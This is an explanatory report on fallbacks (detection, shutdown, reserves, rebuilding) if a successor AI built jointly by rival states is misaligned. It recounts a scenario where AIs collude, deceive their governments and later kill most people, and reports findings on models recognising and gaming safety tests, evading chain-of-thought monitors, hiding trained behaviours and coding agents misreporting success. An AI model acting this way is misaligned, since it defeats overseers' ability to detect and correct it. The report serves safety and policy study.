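# Fallback provisions if a jointly built successor AI turns out to be misaligned

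## What a jointly built successor is and why its failure would hit everyone

A jointly built successor is an advanced AI system that rival powers design together to replace their separate systems. The idea comes from the wider debate about how states could stop racing each other in AI. If two states each fear that the other will gain a decisive military lead, both have reason to hurry, and whichever falls behind has reason to attack while it still can. An agreement to slow down leaves each side with the chips, staff and knowledge to speed up again. A more drastic agreement would have both sides dismantle their own advanced systems and depend on one new system that neither controls alone.

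In this report, that agreement is the settlement, the states or blocs that sign it are the parties, and the new AI is the successor. A successor is misaligned if it pursues goals that its designers did not intend and would reject. It can still excel at everything its owners ask of it, and it may keep obeying them for years because doing so serves another goal. The most dangerous kind would be superintelligent, meaning far more capable than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A fallback is any arrangement the parties make in advance for detecting, stopping, replacing or doing without a misaligned successor.

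No such settlement exists, so any analysis has to rely on a 2008 mailing-list post, a published scenario, some proposals for weaker kinds of cooperation, and analogies with arms control and safety engineering that may not carry over.

### Two AIs that merge

The idea originally concerned AIs rather than states. Wei Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, a post to the SL4 mailing list on advanced AI, compared two ways in which companies can cooperate. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some deals because each knows things the other does not. Merging avoids some of these problems but brings agency costs, the losses a firm suffers when the people running it pursue their own interests. Dai thought merging would be much more attractive to AIs than to companies, because two AIs could give the merged agent exactly the goals they had agreed on.

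The two AIs would create a third and transfer all their information and physical assets to it. Its goal would combine theirs. Dai put this in terms of utility functions, which assign each possible outcome a number for how much an agent wants it. If the two AIs have utility functions U₁ and U₂, the third maximises

U = w·U₁ + (1 − w)·U₂

where w is a weight between 0 and 1 that the two agree on beforehand. Take an example with invented numbers. One outcome is worth 10 to the first AI and nothing to the second, another is worth nothing to the first and 10 to the second, and a compromise is worth 7 to each. With w = 0.5 the merged AI scores them 5, 5 and 7. It picks the compromise, which two rivals might have missed while fighting over the other two.

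Enforcement is usually the hard part of a deal between rivals. Dai proposed doing all of it at the start, by having each AI check during construction that the new one will pursue the agreed goal. He judged this much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. Tim Freeman made a related proposal on the same list, in which both AIs watch the new one being built and then hand their resources to it. After the handover, the original AIs would have no resources left to cheat with or to correct a mistake. Dai speculated that any society of AIs might merge in this way until only a singleton, a single agent without rivals, remained.

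States would be in a worse position than Dai's AIs. Each of his AIs has a utility function that it can copy into the new AI and then check for. A state has no such function, and today's developers do not write a goal into a model. They train behaviour into its weights, the learned numbers that make it up, and cannot yet read its aims from those numbers with any certainty. An inspector could therefore confirm that a data centre runs the agreed weights and still not know what the system will do with its power.

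*Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, a later post on merging, raises the further problem that an AI that lets humans shut it down or change it seemingly cannot merge with one that does not, or that does so on different terms. For states, this implies that before designing the successor, the parties would have to agree on who may switch it off.

### Consensus-1

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) presents the best-known version between states, in a scenario it describes as largely guesswork. In the branch where the race continues, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, runs an AI named Agent-5, which secretly serves the goals of its predecessor, Agent-4. China's leading system, DeepCent-2, is also misaligned. It works out what Agent-5 is doing, because it would do the same in Agent-5's place, but raises no alarm. The two AIs agree to support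 each other's interests against the humans, and each then persuades its own country's military that the other side is building terrifying weapons.

By 2029 the United States and China have armed themselves so heavily that their governments want a way out, and their AIs offer one. A "consensus" successor, Consensus-1, will replace both systems. Its stated purpose is the flourishing of America, China and everyone else. The two superintelligences design the model and its hardware together. Under international monitoring, the United States replaces Agent-5 with Consensus-1 on all of Agent-5's chips, and China follows a similar procedure.

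Nobody in the story cheats on this exchange, and the inspectors count the right thing correctly. The design is at fault, because Consensus-1 inherits the distorted goals of both parents and has no rival. In Dai's formula, if neither U₁ nor U₂ is what people want, no choice of w will fix the sum unless the two errors happen to cancel. Consensus-1 then behaves well for an unusually long time, since waiting makes its eventual success more certain. Diseases and poverty disappear, and public trust grows with each week that passes without trouble. In mid-2030, Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

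A story is weak evidence about what a real settlement would do, and this one requires several things to go wrong. Both AIs are already misaligned, they make a deal with each other, and two governments let them design their own replacement. Real parties could refuse to let the AIs design it, but using human engineers instead would not remove the danger. Engineers from both countries could share a mistaken belief about how to train a safe system, and inspectors from both countries would then approve the result because they held the same belief.

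### Proposals that leave separate systems standing

Two better-known forms of cooperation do not require rivals to dismantle what they have, though they can look like a settlement. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes merging a leading American laboratory with a leading Chinese one, under the invented name "OpenSeek". The laboratory would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version, and the two countries would split the computing power for running them roughly equally. As long as the laboratory stayed ahead of everyone else, neither country would have reason to fear that the other had something better.

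Goldstein and Salib reject AI disarmament as a "nonstarter". They argue that a state that gives up missiles can spend the money on schools, whereas one that gives up advanced AI also gives up medicine, science and wealth. A jointly built successor partly answers this objection, since the rival parties disarm but keep the benefits of AI through the shared system. However, they keep those benefits only as long as the shared system is sound. OpenSeek has a milder form of this weakness, because a flaw in its base model would reach both versions.

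In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill describes a US-led project to build AGI, meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and countries important to chip production, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, but major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. Members would stop training frontier models outside the project. China could join later but would not be a founder, because MacAskill presumes the United States would not accept it as one.

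MacAskill's plan includes two safeguards that also come up in discussions of fallbacks. The leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches in the project's data centres, and each founder would hold an encrypted part of the model's weights, which only two thirds of the founders acting together could unlock. He proposes both to protect against the United States seizing the project, and stopping the AI itself would place different demands on them.

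Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, released *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. It is the most detailed published plan that addresses the collapse of an AI agreement. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that the United States and China would inspect each other's data centres. Existing companies in both countries would keep training their own models under a shared ceiling on capability, so the plan has no single successor.

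### Where governments stand

The talks between Washington and Beijing are about much smaller things. The two governments held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, as Roytburg reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026), and Presidents Trump and Xi agreed later that month to continue it. The official texts quoted in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) differ over the name (the White House prefers "Super Intelligence") but agree on an exchange of views on risks and benefits, another round in November, and a channel for reporting incidents. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out his expectations on 10 November, which covered ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

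Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump announced that they would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would be or when negotiators would produce them. Bessent added that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting includes this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

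No government is known to have proposed a jointly built successor, and the public positions that exist point away from one. Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that AI must always remain under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's remote access to advanced chips. In September, Bessent rejected even a pause, saying "We can't pause" because the Chinese would not. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) quotes his remark while urging both sides to discuss slowing down. The incident channel is probably the only item on this agenda that a settlement would also need, since the parties would have to warn each other quickly if the successor misbehaved.

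### What dismantling takes away

A single point of failure is a component whose failure stops the whole system because nothing else can do its job. A settlement makes the successor a single point of failure. Whether this is a bad bargain depends on what the parties get in return, which some invented numbers help to illustrate.

Suppose that each of two national AIs has an independent 10 per cent chance of being misaligned. The chance that at least one is misaligned is 19 per cent (1 − 0.9²), and the chance that both are is 1 per cent (0.1²). Now suppose that the parties build one successor together instead, and that the extra care they can take without a race halves the risk to 5 per cent. This lowers the chance of having any misaligned AI from 19 to 5 per cent, but raises the chance of having no aligned AI from 1 to 5 per cent.

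Which of these comparisons matters more depends on whether a sound AI could hold a misaligned one in check. Assuming independence also understates the chance that both national systems fail, because laboratories copy each other's methods. If the two always failed together, the chance that at least one fails and the chance that both fail would each be 10 per cent, and the successor would be better on both measures. The arithmetic is therefore not a case against the settlement, but it does show a drawback, since nobody has another system to fall back on if the successor fails.

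One thing the parties give up is an independent tester. A party with its own advanced AI can use it to probe a foreign system, search its code for traps and check its scientific claims. Once the parties have dismantled their systems, inspectors are left with older models, their own judgment and whatever tools the successor helps them make. Kokotajlo and colleagues illustrate how oversight might fail even before the merger. In their scenario, OpenBrain has Agent-2, Agent-3 and Agent-4 watch Agent-5, but the first two are obsolete, Agent-4 is colluding, and Agent-5 designed much of the monitoring system. Humans can still read all the code but cannot understand it.

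The parties also lose a rival AI that could resist the successor. While two powerful AIs exist, each has to account for the other's weapons, spies and hackers, and in *AI 2027* the two systems merge to avoid a fight. After that, Consensus-1 faces only human opposition. A rival AI offers limited protection, since DeepCent-2 saw the danger and took a share of the gains. It would defend its own country only if it were aligned or its interests happened to match the country's. It was therefore already likely that no AI of equal strength would resist, but a merger makes it certain.

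A failed successor could also be hard to replace. A country whose national AI fails can fall back on an older model or rent a foreign one. After a settlement, the old weights may no longer exist, and the successor runs on the compute (chips and data centres) that used to run them. Switching it off would leave power grids, hospitals, banks and armies without advanced AI, perhaps for years. Every party would lose it on the same day, and there would be no unaffected great power to ask for help.

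These losses make each other worse. The parties will want strong evidence that something is wrong before they turn off a system they can't replace, but without a tester they are likely to have only weak evidence. The delay would help a misaligned successor, which could use the time to make itself harder to remove.

### The fallbacks in order of use

The parties could try to put back, in advance, some of what dismantling removes. In roughly the order in which they would reach for them, the fallbacks are:

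1. Detection: tests and monitoring through which the parties could learn that the successor is misaligned.
2. Declaration: a procedure for deciding that it is misaligned, which must also be able to reject a false claim.
3. Shutdown: the legal authority and the physical means to turn it off.
4. Reserve systems: a reserve is AI capacity (chips, weights, power, staff) that the parties keep out of use for an emergency.
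5. Different designs: systems that rest on other methods than the successor does, as a guard against common-cause failure, in which one shared flaw brings down several supposedly separate systems.
6. Human capacity: experts who understand AI without its help, and institutions that can run a state without it.
7. National rebuilding: each party restores advanced AI of its own from what it has kept, and the time this takes is its rebuild time.

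The items are listed in the order they would be used, but some need preparation long in advance. Engineers would need to develop a different design years before it was needed, and a country that has let its experts retire cannot train new ones during the emergency. Reserves and rebuilding plans also give a party the means to defect, that is, to break the settlement for an advantage over the others. This is especially true if its rebuild time is shorter than the detection lag, the time between the start of a secret rebuilding effort and its discovery. A superintelligent successor might also defeat every item on the list, starting with detection.

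## How held-back capacity tempts parties to break the settlement

A party could use its reserve to build a national AI in secret while the successor is working well. Its rivals cannot easily tell whether it intends this or only wants insurance, and the party itself may not have decided. A small model with invented numbers illustrates the conflict between these two uses.

### A model of the choice

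Suppose a good successor is worth 100 to each party. A misaligned one is worth 60 if the fallback works, because the party survives but loses much of what it had, and 0 if the fallback fails. Let p be the probability that the successor is misaligned, and f the probability that the fallback works when the party needs it. A party that keeps to the settlement can then expect

value of staying = 100(1 − p) + 60pf

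A party that defects gets 150 if it succeeds, since it then has the only advanced national AI, and 10 if the others stop it. With a chance of success q, defecting is worth 150q + 10(1 − q), or 10 + 140q. Defection therefore pays once

q > (value of staying − 10) / 140

| Chance the successor is misaligned (p) | Chance the fallback works (f) | Value of staying | Defection pays if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|
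| 0.1 | 0 | 90 | 0.57 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 93 | 0.59 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 70 | 0.43 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 79 | 0.49 |

A working fallback makes staying a little more attractive. At p = 0.1, it adds 3 to the value of staying and raises the limit on q, the chance that defection succeeds, by about 2 percentage points. But if the fallback is a national reserve, it also raises q. If it raised q by 5 percentage points, its owner would be closer to defecting than with no reserve.

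The reserve's insurance value is 60pf, so it shrinks as misalignment becomes less likely. The temptation to defect does not fall with it, because the owner can use the reserve to defect in any year, even if the successor is sound.

As failure becomes more likely, a reserve becomes more valuable as insurance, but its owner also becomes more tempted to defect. Take a reserve with f = 0.5 that gives its owner a 55 per cent chance of defecting successfully, which makes defection worth 87. At p = 0.1, staying is worth 93, so the party stays. At p = 0.3, the insurance value has tripled from 3 to 9, but staying is worth only 79, so the party defects. It switches at a p of about 0.19. Each government acts on its own estimate of p, so a worrying test result could push one party past that point while the others stay below it, even if the successor is sound.

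### Assumptions that change the answer

The payoff of 150 assumes the defector's new AI does what its owner wants. A party that builds in secret and in a hurry has little reason to expect this. Let m be the chance that the defector's AI is misaligned, and suppose success with a misaligned AI is worth nothing. Success is then worth 150(1 − m) on average, and the limit on q becomes (value of staying − 10) / (150(1 − m) − 10).

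If the national AI is as risky as the successor (m = p) and f is 0.5, the limit is 0.66 when both risks are 0.1 and 0.73 when both are 0.3. A higher risk now makes defection less attractive, which reverses the earlier result. With p = 0.1 and m above 0.38, defection would not be worthwhile even if it were certain to succeed.

The temptation to build a national AI therefore depends largely on why the parties think the successor is dangerous. If they believe that nobody knows how to build a safe AI, bad news about the successor gives them no reason to build another. But they will lean towards a national AI if they blame something specific to the successor, such as a compromise in its design or sabotage by the other side. A government will probably find it easier to blame the successor in particular, since its rival helped build it.

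Reserves may also be unequal. Suppose one party has a 65 per cent chance of defecting successfully and the other has a 35 per cent chance. The average of 50 per cent is below the limit of 59 per cent for p = 0.1, but the stronger party is above the limit and defects. A treaty that capped only the total size of the reserves would not prevent this. The weaker party can make the same calculation, and may defect early because it fears the stronger party will move first.

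The limit also depends on the payoff for a failed attempt. If the others quickly forgive a party they catch, so that failure is worth 50 instead of 10, the limit falls from 0.59 to 0.43. Harsh punishment would deter better, but the others might hesitate to impose it on a country whose engineers help run the shared system.

Finally, q depends on the successor's condition. A sound and capable successor would presumably help the other parties find and stop a secret project, perhaps so well that no reserve of a plausible size would be worth using. If so, the temptation is strongest when the successor is weak, offline or under suspicion.

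### Why a promise not to defect carries little weight

The parties might not believe each other's promises to leave their reserves alone. The political scientist James Fearon explained why rational states can doubt such promises in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Because war is costly, there should be some division of whatever is in dispute that both sides prefer to fighting. States can still fail to agree on it because each has private information about its own strength and resolve, and a reason to lie about them. Even when they know everything about each other, they can fail because neither can bind itself to keep the deal, which is known as the commitment problem.

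Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers in a town with no sheriff. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. Neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone. Repeated dealings often keep people honest because a victim can retaliate later, but a gunslinger who is shot in the back may not survive to do so. A party facing a rival with the only advanced AI might be in a similar position.

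Fearon put this into a formula. Two states are dividing something worth 1. State A wins a war with probability a if it strikes first and b if it strikes second, and war costs the two states c₁ and c₂. State A will keep the peace only if its share is at least a − c₁, and State B only if A's share is at most b + c₂. A stable division therefore requires

a − b ≤ c₁ + c₂

With the invented values a = 0.7, b = 0.3 and costs of 0.1 each, A needs at least 0.6 and B will concede at most 0.4, so no division holds. If the costs are 0.25 each, both sides can accept any share for A between 0.45 and 0.55. Fearon doubted that leaders often face the extreme case, where no division holds, since he found none reasoning that way even in July 1914. He thought it more plausible that a large advantage from striking first narrows the range of workable deals and makes other causes of war more dangerous.

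He considered preventive war more common. Here a rising state cannot promise to go easy on a declining one after it has grown stronger. Let the rising state's chance of winning a war be w₁ now and w₂ from the next period on. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight that states give to the next period compared with this one, and let c be the declining state's cost of war. If control of the disputed issue is worth 1 per period, the declining state attacks now when

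δw₂ − w₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Suppose δ = 0.9 and w₁ = 0.4, which are also invented values. If w₂ is 0.45, the shift in power is small, and a war cost above 0.5 is enough to keep the peace. If w₂ is 0.8, the cost would have to exceed 32, even though permanent control of everything in dispute is worth only 10. A large and sudden shift in power can therefore make war rational at almost any cost.

Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argued that such shifts in power lie behind all the cases Fearon had described. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), discussing his work, explain that even the advantage of striking first fits this pattern, because a state that holds back lets the advantage pass to its opponent. Powell wrote that if the shift is large and fast enough, the side that gains strength is certain to want to break its earlier promises. The temporarily strong side foresees this and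 uses its power while it can.

A reserve lets its owner cause such a shift whenever it chooses. Two parties might be equal when they sign and far from equal a year after one of them switches its chips back on. This can lead to conflict even if nobody had bad intentions at the start and the party falling behind does not expect an attack. In Fearon's account, a declining state fights to avoid the peace terms it would have to accept later. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies his theory to states approaching superintelligence. It finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war and attributes more of that risk to commitment problems than to private information.

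The parties could try to bargain the reserves away, but a reserve is a source of bargaining power. Before the Winter War of 1939, Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad. According to Fearon, one of the main reasons was that the Finns feared he would use the islands to press for more. A party that gave up its reserve first would take a similar risk. Fearon also suggested that a rising state could hand over or limit the sources of its new strength so that others have less to fear. Holding reserves in common would be one way to do this.

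### Civil wars and disarmament

The settlement is more like the end of a civil war than a peace treaty between countries, which usually leaves both armies intact. To end a civil war, the two sides have to give up their separate forces and rely on one that neither controls alone.

In *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (1997), Barbara Walter compared 41 civil wars that ended between 1940 and 1990. To be included, a war had to involve the national government, effective resistance by both sides and at least 1,000 battle deaths a year. She counted a settlement as a success only if the parties had drafted it jointly, the opposition survived as a bargaining force and the peace lasted at least five years. She also recorded whether an outside power had promised to protect the two sides while they carried out the agreement. These guarantees ranged from making a public pledge to sending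 10,000 or more troops.

All six wars with an outside guarantee ended in a successful settlement, compared with two of the 35 without one. This comparison overstates the effect of guarantees, because in 24 of the 35 the two sides never negotiated seriously. Among the 17 wars with serious negotiations, all six with a guarantee ended in a successful settlement, as did two of the 11 without. The gap is still wide, but the numbers are small, and outside powers might prefer to guarantee settlements in wars that are about to end anyway. Walter's later book, *Committing to Peace*, tests this possibility on wars that began between 1940 and 1992 and finds few significant links between guarantees and other factors that favour peace. *Liberal Social Reconstruction and the Resolution of Civil Wars in Central America* questions whether guarantees have to be forceful.

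Walter attributes this to disarmament, which takes away what she calls "fall-back defenses". Disarming in stages does not solve the problem, because at some point a group can no longer defend itself, and its rival only has to wait for that point. She adds that a plan with a 95 per cent chance of being safe may look acceptable on paper but still frighten the groups that have to live with it. The payoff model above may therefore make staying look too attractive, since it simply averages a small chance of ruin with the other outcomes. The two settlements that succeeded without guarantees, in Colombia and Yemen, support her account, because neither side in those wars had its own organised army to launch a surprise attack.

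In *Designing Transitions from Civil War* (1999), Walter looks more closely at the 17 negotiations. Eight ended in peace and nine in renewed war. In five of the nine failures, the parties had already reached or signed a settlement. She describes almost exactly the reserve problem, in which a group can protect itself by hiding weapons or keeping its elite soldiers away from the assembly areas, but its rivals may take this as preparation for an attack and stop disarming too.

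Walter's study also includes a case in which retained forces helped. Mozambique's 17-year civil war killed an estimated 900,000 people. The 1992 agreement created a national army of 15,000 government soldiers and 15,000 RENAMO rebels, and until elections it let RENAMO stay in the regions it held. About 6,000 UN peacekeepers oversaw the transition without insisting on full disarmament. After winning the 1994 elections, President Chissano refused to form a coalition government. In response, RENAMO kept control of the five provinces it had won, but it did not return to war, and the peace was still holding when Walter wrote.

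In the model's terms, RENAMO's soldiers raised f much more than q, because they let the rebels survive being cheated but gave them little chance of seizing the country. They were also no secret, and the government had an equal number. Walter's earlier comparison is consistent with this. In Sudan in 1972, northerners and southerners each supplied half of the southern command, and a personal promise from Emperor Haile Selassie of Ethiopia was enough of a guarantee. Lebanon's much thinner 1958 agreement had 14,000 American troops behind it.

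### Armies that merged

If known and balanced forces can steady a peace, the parties might try merging what they keep. Peacemakers often try this after civil wars. Good Authority's *Uniting warring armies after a civil war sounds like a good idea* reports that Caroline Hartzell found plans for a single army in nearly 40 per cent of 128 settlements between 1945 and 2006. Merging armies is meant to solve a problem that *Rebel—Military Integration and Civil War Termination* (Glassmyer and Sambanis, 2008) describes. Rebels lose their bargaining power once they demobilise, and the government can then go back on its word.

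Krebs and Licklider (2016), in *United They Fall*, studied 11 army mergers, including those in Bosnia, Burundi, Lebanon, Mozambique, Rwanda and South Africa, and found little evidence that merging armies keeps the peace. They concluded that the underlying politics decides whether peace lasts. *Misplaced Faith in Military Integration after Civil War*, their policy brief for the Belfer Center, adds that the same politics decides how far a merger succeeds. A well-merged army and a lasting peace can therefore occur together without the first having caused the second.

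If parties keep forces back because they already distrust each other, banning the forces will not remove the distrust, which complicates the case against reserves. The statistics cannot settle the matter, partly because they count agreements to merge forces rather than mergers that took place, as Licklider points out in *The Missing Link(s) Between Military Integration and Civil War Resumption* (Sustainable Security, 2017).

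Licklider also reports that none of the 11 armies collapsed through violence among the new recruits. In Zimbabwe and Sudan, civilian politicians started the new violence. But *Civil–Military Relations and Civil War Recurrence* describes how war returned to Libya in 2014 after a faction defected from the military, and how South Sudan's war began with a split inside its restructured army. People who join a shared force can keep their old loyalties, and so could engineers from rival countries who guard a shared stock of chips.

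### How far the comparison carries over to AI

The two cases are most alike in the structure of the bargain. No higher authority enforces the terms, and each side becomes more vulnerable as it complies. Copies of weights would be at least as easy to hide as rifles.

Unlike rebels who disarm, who may have nothing left, great powers would keep their conventional and nuclear forces. These could help the settlement hold by deterring a rival from exploiting a successful defection, unless the rival's new AI could neutralise them.

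Other differences make a settlement harder to protect. Walter's guarantors were usually much stronger than the groups they protected, but no outside power could protect the United States and China from each other. The successor might be strong enough to act as guarantor, though the parties hold reserves precisely in case it is misaligned.

The reserves also serve a different purpose. A rebel group hides weapons because it fears its opponents, while a party to a settlement could truthfully say that it holds back capacity because it fears the successor. The other parties would have to admit that they fear it too. This shared fear is a reason to permit some reserves, but it also gives a party that plans to defect a respectable excuse for keeping them.

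Mozambique's balance of forces is probably the hardest part to copy. An army of 15,000 soldiers does not grow much larger by itself, and each side could see roughly what the other had. An AI reserve, once running, could help its owner design a better AI, so reserves that were equal when the parties signed might not stay equal for long.

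## How the parties would find out that the successor is misaligned

Every other fallback depends on the parties noticing that something is wrong. They can test the successor, watch it in use, read the reasoning it writes down, examine its internal workings and study incidents. Researchers have tried these methods only on models far weaker than the successor would be, so the results show how well the methods work on an easier problem.

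### Behaviour in tests

A test puts an AI in an invented situation, such as one where breaking a rule would help it finish a task, and records what it does. Developers can repeat a test on each new model to see whether a known fault has come back, and they can stage situations that would be too dangerous to wait for in real life. The main weakness of tests is evaluation awareness, a system's ability to recognise when it is being tested. A misaligned system that recognises a test has a strong reason to behave well until the test is over.

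Training against scheming can remove it or teach a model to hide it better, and the two look the same from outside, as Apollo Research explains in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), its summary of a joint study with OpenAI. The researchers trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to cite and follow rules against deceptive and covert actions, then ran 26 evaluations that differed from the training situations. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini. But the models also more often mentioned being tested, up from 2.3 to 4.5 per cent of samples for o3 and from 0.9 to 5.5 per cent for o4-mini. Further experiments on o3 showed that reasoning about being tested made covert actions less likely, so part of the improvement may come from models recognising the test.

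Evaluation awareness also rises without safety training. In a separate OpenAI training run aimed only at capability, the share of samples in which the model mentioned being tested rose from 2.0 to 20.6 per cent. The parties could not avoid this by pooling their methods, because both countries' models have the problem. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

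Awareness of being tested does not always make a model look better than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in a safety test and in similar real work, and all six did worse in the test. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports a gap of 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Models succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time when they worked out that the test measured whether they respect warnings, but only 22.8 per cent of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference.

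The sample is small and the tests only approximately match real cases, but the result suggests a problem for testing the successor. Today's models often guess wrongly what their examiners want. A much more capable system would presumably guess right, and its scores would then make it look better aligned than it is. Claude Fable 5.2, a model from the American developer Anthropic, may be an early sign of this. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that in one test environment the model's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent when the prompt included a line calling the environment a benchmark. The same line barely affected the previous version, whose rate fell from 57 to 53 per cent. The author calls these findings very tentative.

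### Behaviour in use

A system has fewer clues that someone is checking on it during real work than during a test. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with AI programming assistants and found severe cases of misrepresented success in about 2 per cent of them, and severe cases of monitor evasion in a similar share. Records like these are useful for finding common faults.

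They are much worse at revealing a system that is waiting. If all 8,600 sessions had been clean, we could say with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate of misbehaviour was below about 1 in 2,900 (roughly 3 divided by the number of sessions), but only for sessions of the same kind. Years of good behaviour in hospitals and power grids would not limit the chance of misbehaviour on the first day the successor could take control safely. In *AI 2027*, the merged AI Consensus-1 passes this kind of check for as long as it needs to.

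Access to evidence is another difficulty. OpenAI notes that outside evaluators generally cannot see evidence from real use, because the conversations are private and only the developer holds them. Under a settlement, the most useful records would come from the parties' ministries, banks and armies. Each party would want to inspect the other's records while keeping its own closed, so a fault that appeared in only one country might stay hidden there.

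### Written reasoning and internal workings

Many current models work through a problem in writing before answering, and this text, called a chain of thought, can reveal an intention that the final action conceals. In 2025, researchers from OpenAI and elsewhere described it as a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI systems, according to Gizmodo's coverage of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra release in September 2026.

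OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra states that the model's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI instructed it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from adversarial tests, and it found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol. One would expect better behaviour and less revealing reasoning from an aligned model that thinks more efficiently, but also from a misaligned one that has become more discreet. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods that do not rely on the chain of thought.

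Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they feared competitors would follow OpenAI towards designs whose reasoning humans cannot read at all. Unlike these companies, the parties would have no race to win, so they could require readable reasoning in the successor and accept a slower or less capable system. They would still have to check that the written reasoning reflects how the successor reaches its decisions.

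Looking inside the model avoids relying on what it writes. In experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic weakened internal features associated with fake or suspicious content. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* explains that the model then mentioned less often that it was being tested, and misbehaved more. Such tools could partly undo evaluation awareness, and the experiments show that some of the model's good behaviour depended on it. For the later Claude Mythos 5.2, internal readouts linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts. But cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

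*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides the best public measure of how well audits work. It used 56 versions of an open model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours and trained not to confess it. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, similar to what each party might fear the other had planted in the successor. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about what was hidden, and the attempt counted as a success if any guess was right.

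With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts. The best tool, which used a second model to generate many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0 per cent. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2 per cent. Tools that read the models' internal workings helped with some models but never matched the best methods that did not. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviours planted by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that arise on their own. Every model in the set had a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark cannot measure how often an audit would wrongly flag a sound model.

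### Incidents

Incidents usually persuade people more than test scores do because they are actual failures. After one long-running model misbehaved during internal use, OpenAI paused its deployment and turned the failures into new tests. Improving the model on those tests made it behave more safely after it returned to use. Developers can learn this way only from failures small enough to survive, and a misaligned successor waiting for an opportunity would avoid small failures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) itself cautions that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability.

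### What a test result is worth

Some invented numbers show how much evaluation awareness costs the parties. Suppose they think there is a 10 per cent chance that the successor is misaligned. Their test catches 80 per cent of misaligned systems and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of sound ones. By Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause after seeing the evidence,

P(misaligned after an alarm) = (0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.64

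Out of 1,000 possible successors, 100 would be misaligned and 900 sound. The test would raise 80 correct alarms and 45 false ones, so 64 per cent of alarms would be correct. Of the 875 successors that passed, 20 would be misaligned, or about 2 per cent.

Now suppose that the misaligned systems are deceptive and the test catches only 10 per cent of them.

| | Test catches 80% | Test catches 10% |
|---|---|---|
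| Chance of misalignment before the test | 10% | 10% |
| After an alarm | 64% | 18% |
| After a clean result | 2% | about 10% |

If a misaligned successor would hide its misalignment from the test, the parties would learn almost nothing from a clean result, and even an alarm would probably be false. The parties would not know whether it would. If half of the possible misaligned systems were deceptive, a clean result would lower the risk of misalignment from 10 to about 6 per cent, but deceptive systems would make up 82 per cent of the remaining risk, because the test mostly rules out the systems that are easiest to catch.

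More testing has limited value. To bring the risk below 1 per cent, the parties would need two clean results in a row from the good test, but 45 from the weak one. A sound successor would have only about a 10 per cent chance of getting through 45 weak tests without a false alarm. These figures also hold only if the test results are independent, but a system that recognises one test is likely to recognise the next.

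### Losing an equal examiner

Developers increasingly use AI to examine AI. The investigator in AuditBench was a Claude model. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes auditing agents that change tasks and surroundings in response to what the tested model does. These agents have found faults that the company's fixed tests missed. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own alignment tests on the other's leading public models. Anthropic reported that it had learned about limitations in its own models from OpenAI's results.

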